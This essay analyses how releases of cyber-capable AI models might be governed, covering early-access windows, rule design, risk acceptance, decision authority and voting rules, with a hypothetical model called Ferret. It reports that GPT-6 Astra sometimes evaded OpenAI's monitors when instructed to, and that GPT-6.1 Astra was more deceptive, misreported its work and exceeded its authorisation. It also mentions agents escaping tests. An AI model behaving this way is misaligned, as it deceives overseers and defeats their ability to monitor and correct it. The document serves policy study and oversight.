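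A company or government can write criteria before the next model is ready, so Anthropic would have a weaker case for later models if it argued that it had no time for a public procedure. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* shows that the company was still limiting Mythos 5.1 to a small set of organisations it had vetted. The US government has also become involved. It had to approve the return of Mythos 5 to some American organisations after export controls interrupted access, and it selected users for OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

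Anthropic may have to share the task anyway, because it expects hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need the most advanced cyber tools. If vetting each one took ten hours of staff time, the first 200 would take one person about a year, but 300,000 would take 1,500 people about a year. Hospital associations, national cyber-security agencies and open-source foundations already know many of the candidates and could nominate them, while the developer or a public authority could set the security conditions. Nominating bodies might favour their own members, so they would need published criteria too.

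### The Oracle's Gambit

Landolt and colleagues examine how long early access should last. They model a release as a game between a developer, a defender and an attacker, and look for the developer's best choice when the other two respond as well as they can.

The developer moves first and commits to a window, which is the number of rounds in which the defender has the new AI model and the attacker has only the previous one. Each round represents seven days. A window of zero means that both sides receive the new model at the same time. The developer can also choose an embargo, which withholds the new model from both sides for all 48 rounds of the game.

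The defender and attacker then race to work on the same software flaws, each attempting one step per round. The defender has to find a flaw, write a repair, test it and ship it. Users install the repair gradually, and all of them are protected nine rounds after it ships. The attacker only has to find the flaw and build a working attack. It can also work backwards to the flaw from a repair the defender has already shipped. Each side's chance of completing a step depends on its AI model, except that shipping a tested repair always succeeds. Once the attacker is ready, it can attack in every remaining round, but it does less damage as more users install the repair.

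To solve the game, the researchers start from the last round and work backwards to find each side's best move. They repeat the calculation for every possible window and compare the developer's payoff, which for a window of W rounds is

U(W) = u(W) − cW

Here u(W) is the defender's welfare, which falls as the damage from attacks and the cost of the defender's own work rise, and c is the developer's cost of withholding the model for one round. The best window is the one with the highest payoff.

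The researchers' estimated success rates show why a head start helps. The researchers estimate a 0.31 chance of finding a flaw with Mythos Preview in each round, so finding one takes an average of 1/0.31, or about 3.2 rounds. The times below are the sums of the average waits for each step for a single flaw, excluding attacks based on a shipped repair.

| Who has which AI model | Attacker ready after | Defender ships repair after |
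|---|---|---|
| Both have Claude Opus 4.6 | 11.7 rounds | 13.2 rounds |
| Both have Mythos Preview | 7.1 rounds | 10.2 rounds |
| Defender has Mythos Preview, attacker has Opus 4.6 | 11.7 rounds | 10.2 rounds |

When both sides move to the better model, both get faster, but the attacker's lead grows from about 1.5 rounds to 3.1. When only the defender has it, the defender finishes about 1.5 rounds ahead. Landolt and colleagues conclude that the defender's welfare depends on the gap between the two sides' abilities and hardly at all on the level they share. When both sides moved from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, attack frequency rose from 0.27 to 0.34 and the defender's welfare barely changed.

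For the move from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, with two flaws in the game, the best window was 24 rounds, or about 168 days. Compared with immediate public release, it reduced the frequency of attacks by about a fifth, from 0.34 to 0.27. The defender's welfare improved by 3.48, where 1 is the damage from one attack before anybody has installed the repair. The researchers deducted 0.05 per round for delay, or 1.2 over 24 rounds, which left a net gain of 2.28.

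These figures also suggest that Ferret's planned eight-week head start is too short. If Ferret had the success rates estimated for Mythos Preview, the head start would end about 15 days before the maintainers shipped an average repair, which hospitals would then still have to install.

### How far to trust the 168 days

The researchers had no direct measurements of the success rates, so they asked GPT-5.1 to estimate them. They gave it test results and other evidence, and had it answer in five roles, including a malware specialist and a compliance officer. They used the average estimates as the rates in the game. Five roles played by one model may share the same mistakes, so agreement among them is much weaker evidence than agreement among five independent experts.

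To test whether errors in these estimates would change the result, Landolt and colleagues solved the game again with 150 random sets of rates for each of four successive model upgrades. Some early access was the best choice in 80% to 95% of cases, and the share was highest for the move to Mythos Preview. They based the random variation on how much the five roles disagreed, so the check would miss an error that all five shared. The check also used only one flaw, and its median window for Mythos Preview was 12 rounds, half the headline figure. These results support giving some head start, but they give little reason to insist on 168 days.

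The cost of delay is an assumption too. The researchers could not find it in public data, so they tried a range of values and chose one that made a window of intermediate length best. If a round of delay cost more than 0.145, the 24-round window would be worse than immediate release, though a shorter one might still be worthwhile. The nine rounds for installing repairs are based on an industry average of about 63 days, which would be far too short for the 50 hospitals whose equipment supplier needs five months.

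Other simplifications could shift the result in either direction. The defender can see exactly how far the attacker has got, which overstates the defender's strength. The attacker cares only about doing damage, regardless of its own costs, which overstates the harm. The game also has no rival developers. If a competitor released an equally capable model after 10 rounds, attackers could use that one, and the remaining 14 rounds of Anthropic's delay would do little good.

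Of the success rates the researchers varied in the game, those for testing and writing repairs affected the defender's welfare most. This result does not depend on the exact window, and it fits Anthropic's experience that repair had become the bottleneck. Paying for more engineers to check and install repairs might therefore protect people more than giving more organisations a tool for finding flaws.

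The game cannot show who should choose the defenders, because it has only one defender, who can repair any flaw. Suppose Ferret's developer has room for one more partner and must choose between the maintainer of a program used in 200 hospitals and the maintainer of an accounting program used by 40,000 small firms. The developer could calculate a good window for either, but it would still have to decide whose safety to put first.

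The game also leaves out the risk that an attacker obtains the new model early, which grows with the number of defenders who have access. Suppose each defender has a 0.5% chance of letting an attacker obtain the model during the window, independently of the others. With 50 defenders, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.995⁵⁰, or about 22%. With 200, it is about 63%. More defenders would repair more software but make a leak more likely, so someone would have to decide how many to include.

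Landolt and colleagues let the developer set the window, but a public authority could make the same calculation. The authority might choose differently, since the researchers acknowledge that a developer concerned with its private cost of delay may pick a shorter window than is best for society.

### Prescribing a safeguard or setting a result

A public authority can influence safeguards without choosing each one. It can write a prescriptive rule, which requires a particular method, such as having every developer check customers' identities. It can also write an outcome-based rule, which sets a result and lets the developer decide how to achieve it. For example, the rule might require that one account have no more than a 10% chance of obtaining a working attack from Ferret in a day.

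In testing, the protected version of Ferret still produced a working attack in 2% of attempts. If the developer blocks an account after five suspicious requests, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6%, which meets the limit. If it instead improved Ferret's refusals until only 0.1% of attempts succeeded, it could allow 100 attempts, because 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ is about 9.5%. Hospital technicians, who often make requests that look suspicious, might much prefer the second method. An outcome-based rule lets the developer discover this and change its method, in line with Hayek's argument.

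However, the result that the rule requires has to match the harm it is meant to prevent. A gang with 20 accounts could make five attempts on each. If each attempt had a 2% chance of success, the gang would have about an 87% chance of at least one working attack, even though every account met the limit. The authority could set the limit per gang instead, but the developer may be unable to tell which accounts belong together. Checking identities would then help, and a prescriptive rule might be the simplest way to make all developers do it.

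Prescriptive rules are easier to check, because an inspector can see whether a company verifies identities or encrypts its weights. They can also help small developers that lack the staff to invent and test their own methods. But a company may keep following a required procedure after attackers have learned to defeat it. The authority may still have to rely largely on prescribed methods for protecting weights, because it cannot safely wait for thefts to show which developer's security was inadequate.

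The same choice arises with timing. Security researchers who discover a flaw usually give the software's maker 90 days to fix it before they publish, and sometimes another 30. Landolt and colleagues cite economic research that favours a deadline like this, long enough to prepare a fix but short enough to make the maker hurry. This weakens the case for letting maintainers alone set the length of their head start, although they know best how long fixes take.

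An outcome-based alternative would let the developer release Ferret to the public once a given share of hospitals had installed a repair. The 150 quick hospitals would meet a 75% target within days. A target of 95% would make everyone wait about five months for the equipment supplier, which could hold up the release by working slowly. A final date would limit how long the supplier could delay the release, and the authority could grant an extension if the supplier showed that it needed one.

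Both kinds of rule require somebody to understand the risk in advance. In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) favour polycentric governance of AI and criticise testing and certification schemes for assuming that people can specify and contain a system's risks beforehand. An authority that required identity checks might not foresee agents that break out of their tests, and one that limited successful attacks per account would not be measuring such escapes.

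An outcome-based rule at least lets developers respond to a new method of attack without waiting for the authority to rewrite its instructions. Some proposals go further and would have competing private regulators work out the methods while a government sets the required results. Either way, somebody has to retest the system when it changes. If a customer gives Ferret a new tool that raises its success rate from 2% to 6%, five attempts would have a 27% chance of producing a working attack, and the developer's original test would no longer show that Ferret met the limit.

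## Who should accept the remaining risk?

A developer can test Ferret, strengthen its safeguards and test it again, but some risk will remain. Suppose analysts estimate that the planned release would contribute to 0.8 successful ransom attacks on hospitals a year, or four every five years. To decide whether the release should go ahead, somebody still has to judge how many attacks are tolerable, what benefit would justify them, and whether the hospitals at risk should have a say.

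Safety-critical industries make part of this judgement in advance by adopting acceptance criteria, which are rules for deciding how much risk is acceptable. Different criteria can lead to different decisions from the same evidence.

### Acceptance criteria applied to Ferret

A fixed limit is the simplest criterion. American aviation's limit is one in a billion per flight-hour. Ziosi and colleagues cite the UK nuclear industry, which treats a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and a risk below one in a million as broadly acceptable.

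Between limits like these, an organisation can reduce risk to a level "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which requires it to keep adding protections until the burden of the next one would be far out of proportion to the risk it removes. Another principle, used in European transport regulation, is that a new system should add no more risk than the existing state of the art. Frontier developers make a similar argument when they claim that a model adds little to the danger from models already available.

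Suppose each successful attack on a hospital costs $20 million. Ferret's developer could check customers' identities for $1 million a year, which would cut expected attacks from 0.8 to 0.6 a year. For another $60 million a year, it could also pay people to review every suspicious request, which would cut expected attacks to 0.4. A rival's model, already on sale, contributes to 0.9 attacks a year. The fixed limit is 0.5 attacks a year.

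| Version of Ferret | Expected attacks a year | Fixed limit of 0.5 | ALARP | No worse than the rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned release | 0.8 | Reject | Reject | Accept |
| With identity checks | 0.6 | Reject | Accept | Accept |
| With identity checks and human review | 0.4 | Accept | Accept | Accept |

ALARP requires the identity checks because they cost $1 million and prevent $4 million of damage. It doesn't require human review, which would cost $15 million and prevent another $4 million of damage. The comparison with the rival's model lets the developer skip both measures only because that model is worse.

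That comparison makes sense if the gangs using Ferret would otherwise use the rival's model, since Ferret would then add few attacks. But if different gangs use the two models, the models will contribute to 1.7 attacks a year between them. A fixed limit for each model has a similar weakness, because ten models that each just meet it could together contribute to five attacks. Somebody would have to set a limit for the whole industry and divide it among the developers.

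Uncertainty in the risk estimate could change the results again. If the true risk could be 50% higher than the estimate, even the most protected version of Ferret might contribute to 0.6 attacks, which would exceed the fixed limit. The EU's code of practice requires a safety margin, but Ziosi and colleagues found that developers often leave one out.

The table also leaves out the attacks that Ferret would prevent. Suppose the 150 hospitals that can install repairs quickly would suffer two fewer attacks a year, while the extra 0.8 attacks would fall on the 50 hospitals waiting for their equipment supplier. Some risk managers accept a new risk if it reduces other risks by at least as much. By that standard, even the planned release is acceptable, because it would prevent 1.2 more attacks a year than it would cause. Staff at the 50 hospitals could reasonably object that they would bear the harm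 while other hospitals benefited.

Cost-benefit analysis has the same difficulty, and Ziosi and colleagues add that it handles deep uncertainty and unquantifiable harms badly. They describe robust decision-making, an alternative from climate planning that tests each option against many possible futures instead of relying on a single estimate. Somebody still has to decide which results would be good enough.

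### The case for the developer

*Final Authority in AI Governance* (Wang, 2026) compares the claims of AI developers with those of the organisations that use their models. The case for the developer starts with the fact that it sees the training process, the test results and the early signs of danger before anyone else does. Some mistakes are also irreversible, so someone has to act before a dangerous capability spreads, and the developer can act immediately because it controls the model.

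OpenAI's first response to Astra's hacking ability suggests that a developer can act faster than an outside agency. On 7 August 2026, the company said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out a Critical level of ability. It paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. An outside agency would probably have needed longer just to obtain the results.

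A developer's knowledge and speed are good reasons to let it stop a release, but weaker reasons to let it accept the risk. Stopping Ferret's release would cost the developer money and make its customers wait, whereas going ahead may harm hospitals that never bought Ferret. Letting the developer accept the risk because it knows more assumes that whoever knows most about a risk may decide how much of it other people should bear. That principle doesn't hold in medicine, where a surgeon usually knows far more than the patient about an operation but still needs the patient's consent.

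Wang calls this problem "authority without consequence". A developer does face some consequences, including lawsuits and lost customers, but it also earns money from the release. ARI, an American policy group, argues that the release of dangerous models should not depend on a developer's judgement alone. It praises Anthropic for withholding Mythos Preview from general sale, but points out that little would compel the next developer to do the same. It also repeats an allegation that OpenAI released an earlier model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without some safeguards that critics believed its High cyber rating required.

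### The case for the deploying organisation

Wang argues that an organisation using AI should usually have the final say over what the AI does within it. Whether an action is acceptable often depends on local facts, such as who may receive a file or approve a change to a live system. The organisation knows these facts and will have to answer for the result.

Suppose a hospital's AI agent, running on Ferret, proposes to restart the prescription system at two in the morning. Ferret's developer would see a routine command, but the hospital knows that a ward needs the system that night and which manager can approve an interruption. The hospital should decide whether to allow the restart, even if the developer understands Ferret much better.

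But hospitals differ in skill, and they can't see a model's hidden abilities. Wang responds that developers should provide minimum safeguards and disclose more about the risks, while the hospital keeps the final decision about the action. Wang also cites an IBM survey in which two-thirds of technology executives were accountable for AI systems they did not fully control. Giving these organisations more authority would at least bring their authority closer to their responsibility.

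None of this gives deploying organisations a good claim to accept the risk of releasing Ferret. A criminal gang with an account also deploys the model and knows how it plans to use it. A hospital that refuses to buy Ferret can still be harmed by others' use of it. Wang limits the argument accordingly, leaving release to the "provider / upstream authority" and recommending joint control where both catastrophic risk and local consequences matter.

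Wang gives deploying organisations authority over actions partly because they bear the consequences, but gives developers authority over release because they see the danger first. If bearing the consequences mattered equally for release, potential victims would have a strong claim to authority over it. Wang compares only developers and deploying organisations, and doesn't assess a body that would act for those victims.

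Wang's evidence is also limited because it relies heavily on public documents, which may not show how companies decide in practice. Wang favours Proof-Carrying Agent Actions, a design for approving and recording what AI agents do, but acknowledges being closer to that design than to most alternatives, which may have biased the comparison.

### The case for a public body

The argument for a public body is that much of the harm from a release may fall on people who have no commercial relationship with the developer and cannot avoid the harm by declining to use the model. If these people should have some control over the risks that others impose on them, a body answerable to them has a better claim to accept those risks than a company does. A public body could also add up the risks from all developers and limit the total.

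The main weakness is that the body may not answer to the people at risk. An elected government answers mainly to its own citizens, while a gang using Ferret could attack hospitals anywhere. Officials may also want to help a national industry, or may refuse a useful model because they fear blame. An agency with little technical knowledge could accept a risk it doesn't understand.

A government could reduce the knowledge problem by setting only the criterion, as the aviation regulator does, and leaving the methods to the developer. But applying a limit of 0.5 attacks a year requires a credible estimate of how many attacks to expect, and this is much harder to produce than the invented figures used here. Ziosi and colleagues note that some dangers, such as losing control of an AI system, have no relevant historical record. Until estimates improve, a public body would often have to judge the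 evidence for each model itself.

### A named person and a stop that works

Any of these bodies could use a committee to obscure who made a decision. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a test of whether an organisation really controls its AI decisions. The organisation must identify the person who owns the decision, the date the arrangement took effect, a number that outsiders can measure, and a stop mechanism that someone has used or tested. If nobody has done either, the organisation should admit it.

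For Ferret, the answer might state that the chief executive, Maria Lund, has had final authority over releases since 1 January 2027. Reviewers have raised nine objections since then, and two of them changed a release plan. The company last tested its ability to shut Ferret down on 12 February, with independent observers present. Rosenbacke and colleagues consider the number of decisions changed after a challenge especially informative. The number of stops is harder to interpret, because frequent stops may reflect careful supervision or poor preparation.

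They also want a record of each important decision before anyone acts on it. The record would show who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision, who made it and whether someone could still reverse it. The public would see a summary, and a supervisor would keep the challengers' names confidential so that junior employees could object safely.

Naming one person could improve the decision because that person has a reason to ask for missing evidence before signing. If OpenAI had required one executive to approve the restart of its evaluations on 7 July, that executive might have asked why the package service had crashed, and learned about the message board before the attack on Hugging Face. But this is only a plausible guess. Rosenbacke and colleagues rely on theory and on precedents from other fields, and they acknowledge that the theory doesn't show their measures would work. Three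 of the four also work on tools for this kind of decision review.

Naming someone can make decisions worse if that person expects blame whenever something goes wrong. Rosenbacke and colleagues mention surgeons who keep their death rates low by refusing the sickest patients. Lund would face a similar incentive, because nobody can identify the hospitals that Ferret saves from attack, but everyone will hear about a hospital that a gang attacks with it. If Lund expects blame for the 0.8 extra attacks and no credit for the two prevented, she may refuse a release that would reduce the total number of attacks.

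A company could also choose a junior employee to take the blame for a decision its leaders had already made. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore want the decision owner to be senior and reviewers to judge the decision by the evidence and warnings available at the time. They concede that this only partly solves the problem. Their proposal is most likely to help if the named person can see all the evidence and has the power to refuse. Without that power, the person would mostly serve as someone to blame.

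### What a safety case gives the person who decides

Someone in Lund's position might receive hundreds of pages of test results. A safety case organises them into an argument that shows which evidence each conclusion depends on. The conclusion of Ferret's safety case might be that the release will contribute to no more than 0.5 attacks on hospitals in its first year. That could depend on three other claims: Ferret refuses most dangerous requests, identity checks stop gangs from opening new accounts, and hospitals install repairs before the public gets access.

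Lund can examine each supporting claim separately. The claim about repairs fails, because 50 hospitals need five months and the planned head start is eight weeks. She could then ask for a longer head start or reject the release. ARI values safety cases because they require developers to state their assumptions and remaining uncertainties.

The April 2026 review by Ziosi and colleagues finds that methods for building safety cases for frontier AI are still at an early stage, with little guidance on how to bring the results of risk analysis into the argument. Engineers developed safety cases for mature technical systems, whose hazards they understood fairly well. Safety cases are less useful when the hazards are numerous, poorly defined or difficult to model, and they can't rule out dangers that nobody has thought of. A well-organised argument may then give readers too much confidence.

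Developers have also used safety cases for particular risks rather than the whole release. Suppose Lund receives five convincing cases, each showing that a different kind of catastrophe has at most a 1% chance. If the risks are independent and each is at that limit, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9%, so the release as a whole would exceed a 1% limit even though every case meets it.

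Ziosi and colleagues found that developers' frameworks often don't explain how to combine risks. Risks are harder to add up when one involves financial losses and another involves discrimination. It is also unclear whether one unacceptable risk should block the release of an otherwise acceptable model. A safety case can show Lund these choices, but she or someone else still has to make them.

### OpenAI's decision to release GPT-6 Astra

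In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, OpenAI stated that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm for release". The company had delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened those safeguards. In the statement, it did not estimate the harm that might still occur or define "sufficiently", so readers could not tell how much risk it had accepted. "Minimize" resembles the language of ALARP, but for a full ALARP argument OpenAI would also have to explain which further protections it had rejected as too costly.

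Much of the evidence compared Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests using prompts designed to defeat its safeguards, Astra failed to refuse 8.5% of forbidden cyber requests, about a fifth of Sol's 41%. But Astra is also much better at hacking. If each successful request let an attacker do ten times as much damage, the expected damage from the same number of requests would roughly double. A better refusal rate therefore cannot establish that the total risk has fallen. These rates also don't measure the danger of the released system, because OpenAI had other safeguards that might stop such requests.

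OpenAI also accepted different risks for different users. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), organisations in its Daybreak trusted-access programme got the model first, and paying ChatGPT customers and software developers were due to follow within days. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* explains that the standard version refuses advanced cyber tasks, such as writing a working demonstration of an attack. Only a small group of testers initially had access for advanced cyber-security work. This let OpenAI offer Astra widely without accepting the full cyber risk for every user, but the company acknowledged that its safeguards would also interrupt legitimate work, including by defenders.

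OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release on 3 September, described a further trade-off. Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions, but its written reasoning was also less likely to contain incriminating information. When testers instructed Astra to evade OpenAI's monitors, it sometimes succeeded. A better-behaved model could therefore leave more failures undetected. For example, using invented rates, if Sol misbehaves in 100 of every million tasks and monitors miss 10% of those cases, 10 go undetected. If Astra misbehaves in only 50 but monitors miss 40%, 20 go undetected. OpenAI had to decide whether the improvement in behaviour justified the weaker monitoring.

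Six days after the release, OpenAI updated the system card to explain that an absence of observed failures did not establish that Astra would be reliable in other settings. UK AISI's simulated supply-chain attacks had given a concrete reason for that caution. The update does not necessarily mean the original decision was wrong, but anyone relying on the first version would have had less information about the uncertainty.

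*Path to Astra* meets parts of the test proposed by Rosenbacke and colleagues. It is dated, includes measurable results and describes pauses that OpenAI had used. But it attributes the judgement to "we" and doesn't name the person who accepted the risk. It also doesn't report how many objections reviewers raised or whether any changed the decision.

### OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to introduce in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests, sometimes misreported what it had done, and tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without asking. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation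 and communicating its work to users.

NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports Jain's comment that the model was also less prone to "model laziness", such as giving up when a task became difficult. Jain said safety decisions involve a trade-off, but in this case the gain in persistence did not outweigh the problems with honesty and authorisation. That is a value judgement, and a customer who mainly wanted difficult tasks finished might have decided differently.

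Comparing each model with the previous one can let total risk rise, but it may have helped to prevent that with GPT-6.1 Astra. Jain said the model did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, according to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. A rule against any decline in safety would have rejected the model, while a fixed limit might have accepted it, depending on the scores. The article didn't identify the evaluations, so its readers could not check whether OpenAI had held both Astra models to the same standard. Stelling and colleagues had warned that outsiders have little basis for judging developers' practices without binding commitments or independent oversight.

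OpenAI gave up a planned product a day before its annual developer conference. This shows that it was willing to refuse a release, but it is only weak evidence that a developer should also have the authority to accept risk. Shelving the model delayed a benefit to customers, while releasing it could have harmed people who had never agreed to use it.

A developer that keeps a model from the public must still decide whether and how to use it internally. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI required alignment tests before internal use and a period of restricted access before more employees could use it as a coding agent. Monitors also alerted staff who could stop a task. Someone must still accept the risk that remains after these protections, and outsiders may bear part of it, as Hugging Face did in July.

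## How do vetoes and majority votes change the errors made?

If several bodies share a release decision, the rule for combining their answers affects which mistakes they make. Dangerous models are more likely to be released if any one body can approve a release alone, while safe and useful models are more likely to be withheld if any one body can veto it.

### Five bodies judge Ferret

Suppose a version of Ferret is unsafe, meaning its risk exceeds an agreed limit. Five bodies examine it, and each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly calling it safe.

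If one approval is enough for release, all five bodies have to judge correctly to prevent it. The chance of that is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so Ferret gets out in 41% of cases. If all five must approve, they must all make the same mistake, and the chance falls to 0.1⁵, or 0.001%. When the rule requires at least k approvals, the chance of release is

P = Σ C(5, j) × 0.1ʲ × 0.9⁵⁻ʲ, added up from j = k to j = 5

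Here j is the number of bodies that wrongly approve, and C(5, j) is the number of ways to choose j bodies from five. A majority needs three approvals, so the sum is 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵, or 0.86%.

Now suppose Ferret is safe and each body has a 10% chance of wrongly calling it unsafe. The same figures appear in reverse order.

| Approvals needed | Chance of releasing an unsafe model | Chance of blocking a safe model |
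|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 2 of 5 | 8.1% | 0.046% |
| 3 of 5 (majority) | 0.86% | 0.86% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.046% | 8.1% |
| 5 of 5 (each has a veto) | 0.001% | 41% |

The best rule depends on how serious each kind of error is. In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, Sah and Stiglitz (1988) studied the same choice for organisations that accept or reject economic projects. They found that majority rule is best when members are equally prone to both errors and the average project would break even. If bad projects are more common or do more damage, the organisation may need to require more approvals.

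For Ferret, assume that safe and unsafe models are equally common and that blocking a safe one costs $10 million in lost benefits. Requiring four approvals instead of three blocks nine more safe models for each unsafe release it prevents, so it is worthwhile only if an unsafe release does more than $90 million of damage. Requiring a fifth approval blocks 729 more safe models for each unsafe release it prevents, which raises the threshold to $7.29 billion.

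If only attacks on hospitals counted, Ferret's expected damage without safeguards was $80 million, and a majority would be the best rule. Counting attacks on small firms too raised the expected damage to $230 million, and the best rule would then be to require four approvals. Unanimity makes sense for much larger disasters, such as an engineered pandemic.

### Shared mistakes and Condorcet's jury theorem

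Real reviewers are seldom fully independent. All five might rely on the developer's test report, or use a benchmark with the same blind spot. Suppose that 30% of the time they share a single judgement, which has a 10% chance of being wrong, and otherwise judge separately. Under majority rule, the chance of releasing an unsafe model becomes

0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.0086 = 3.6%

The other rules use the same formula, with their own figure in place of 0.0086.

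| Rule | Unsafe releases with independent judgements | Unsafe releases with one shared judgement 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Any one can release | 41% | 31.7% |
| Majority | 0.86% | 3.6% |
| All must agree | 0.001% | 3.0% |

Unanimity loses most of its advantage because its failure rate rises about 3,000-fold. None of these rules can bring the rate below 3%, since all five bodies vote the same way when they make the same mistake. Adding a reviewer who runs a different test might help, but adding fifty who read the same report would not.

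This limits what one can conclude from a famous argument for majority voting, the jury theorem that the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. The theorem applies to a group choosing between two answers, one of which is correct. It assumes that the members judge independently and that each has the same chance, above one half, of being right. The majority's chance of being right then rises towards 100% as the group grows. If each body is right 90% of the time, a majority of three is right 97.2% of the time and a majority of five 99.1%.

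The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains why independence is hard to achieve. A secret ballot stops voters from copying one another, but shared misleading evidence can still lead them to the same mistake. In a newer version of the theorem that allows for this problem, larger groups still do better, but even a huge group remains fallible. In the Ferret example, a majority vote would catch at most 97% of unsafe models, however large the group.

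The theorem also requires that the question being voted on has a correct answer. Whether Ferret will contribute to more than 0.5 attacks a year is a factual question, even if nobody can answer it yet. But philosophers dispute whether value judgements, such as whether people should tolerate 0.5 attacks a year, can be correct in the sense the theorem requires. The theorem therefore gives more support to voting on test results than to voting on whether to accept a risk, although a vote may still be a fair way to settle a disagreement about values.

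### When the majority outvotes the specialist

A body that judges most models correctly may still be bad at spotting a particular hazard. Suppose that Ferret can disable hospital scanners and that only one of the five bodies, a medical-equipment laboratory, knows how to test for this. The laboratory detects it with probability 0.9, and each of the others with probability 0.1.

To block Ferret by majority, the laboratory needs at least two of the other four to agree with it. If it misses the problem, at least three of them must notice it without its help. The chance that a majority catches the hazard is

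0.9 × 0.0523 + 0.1 × 0.0037 = 4.7%

where 0.0523 is the chance that at least two of the four detect it and 0.0037 the chance that at least three do. If each body has a veto, the hazard gets through only when all five miss it, so the chance of catching it is 1 − 0.1 × 0.9⁴, or 93.4%.

The laboratory alone would have caught the hazard 90% of the time. If it decides by majority vote with two of the other bodies, the figure falls to 17%, and with all four it falls to 4.7%. Condorcet's theorem doesn't apply here, because four of the five voters are right less than half the time about this hazard.

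A four-to-one vote for release can therefore be evidence for or against a model's safety. Assume again that safe and unsafe models are equally common, and that each body raises a false alarm about 10% of safe models. If all five bodies are equally skilled and independent, the vote makes Ferret 729 times as likely to be safe as unsafe. If the question is whether Ferret can disable scanners and only the laboratory objects, the hazard is nine times as likely to be real as not. The four approvals are not evidence either way in that case, because those bodies would approve Ferret 90% of the time whether or not it could disable scanners.

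This is a good reason to give the laboratory a veto, but a weak one for giving vetoes to all five bodies. A veto for the laboratory alone catches 90% of the scanner hazards and blocks 10% of safe models. Giving all five bodies a veto raises those figures to 93.4% and 41%. Limiting each veto to its holder's specialism keeps most of the protection, but five such vetoes with the same rate of false alarms would still block 41% of safe models.

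A reasoned override could reduce that number. The laboratory would have to explain its objection and show its evidence, and the other four could overrule it only if they all agreed. Suppose that, after seeing the evidence, each of the four independently rejects 40% of sound objections and 80% of mistaken ones. Together they would overrule about 2.6% of sound objections and 41% of mistaken ones. The laboratory's veto would then catch 88% of scanner hazards instead of 90%, and block about 6% of safe models instead of 10%.

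Sharing evidence could also improve the majority vote. If each of the four recognised a sound objection 60% of the time, the majority would catch about 74% of scanner hazards instead of 4.7%. Discussion makes the bodies less independent, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that it usually improves individual judgement enough to be worthwhile. Discussion can also spread a persuasive error, so the override should require written reasons that someone outside the group can check.

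### The unilateralist's curse

In 1859, a landowner named Thomas Austin had a dozen or two rabbits shipped from England to Australia, expecting them to do little harm. The rabbits went on to destroy large areas of land. Many other people could have done the same as Austin, but it took only one person to cause the damage. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses this case to illustrate a problem that arises whenever each of several people can act without the others' consent.

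In their model, N agents each estimate the value of an action, and each acts if the estimate is positive. An estimate is the true value plus a random error. If the action is really harmful, each agent has some chance p of mistakenly thinking it beneficial. The chance that at least one of them acts is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

With p = 0.1 and five agents, this is the 41% from the Ferret example. With 20 agents it is 88%.

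In the model, all the agents want what is best for everyone, and their errors are independent and no more likely to be optimistic than pessimistic. The action is equally good or bad whoever takes it. The problem arises even without greed or recklessness, because the most optimistic agent decides for the whole group. Adding agents therefore makes a harmful action more likely, whereas in the jury theorem adding members makes the majority more reliable.

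Bostrom and colleagues treat vetoes as the same problem in reverse, because the most pessimistic member decides. They mention the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block a resolution. Some vetoes there may reflect an honest judgement about the common good, while others may serve a national interest. A rival company with a veto over Ferret would have a similar conflict of interest, which is another reason to require evidence for an objection.

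Agents who understand the problem can reduce it without a formal vote. Each can ask what it would believe if it were the only one that wanted to act. With five equally skilled developers and the 10% error rates used above, if only one considered Ferret safe, the odds would be 729 to 1 that it was wrong. In one version of the model by Bostrom and colleagues, where true values and errors both have a standard deviation of 1, two agents should each act only if they estimate the benefit to be above 0.54. With four agents, the threshold rises to 1. *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed* also objects to treating the curse as a problem for all agents, regardless of how rational they are.

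This adjustment would be difficult because developers would need to know how many others could release a similar model and how reliable everyone's judgement was. Commercial pressure also discourages it. Bostrom and colleagues suggest a majority vote as one alternative, and in their five-agent model it comes close to the best possible result. But if only the developers able to build Ferret could vote, the hospitals it might harm would have no say. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge this problem but do not settle whether everyone affected should vote.

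The whole argument faces a historical objection. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most colleagues with access presumably thought he shouldn't. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* stresses that the 2016 paper acknowledges the historical record doesn't clearly favour conformity. Sah and Stiglitz (1984), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, also thought the more plausible conditions were those that favour organisations in which one approval is enough.

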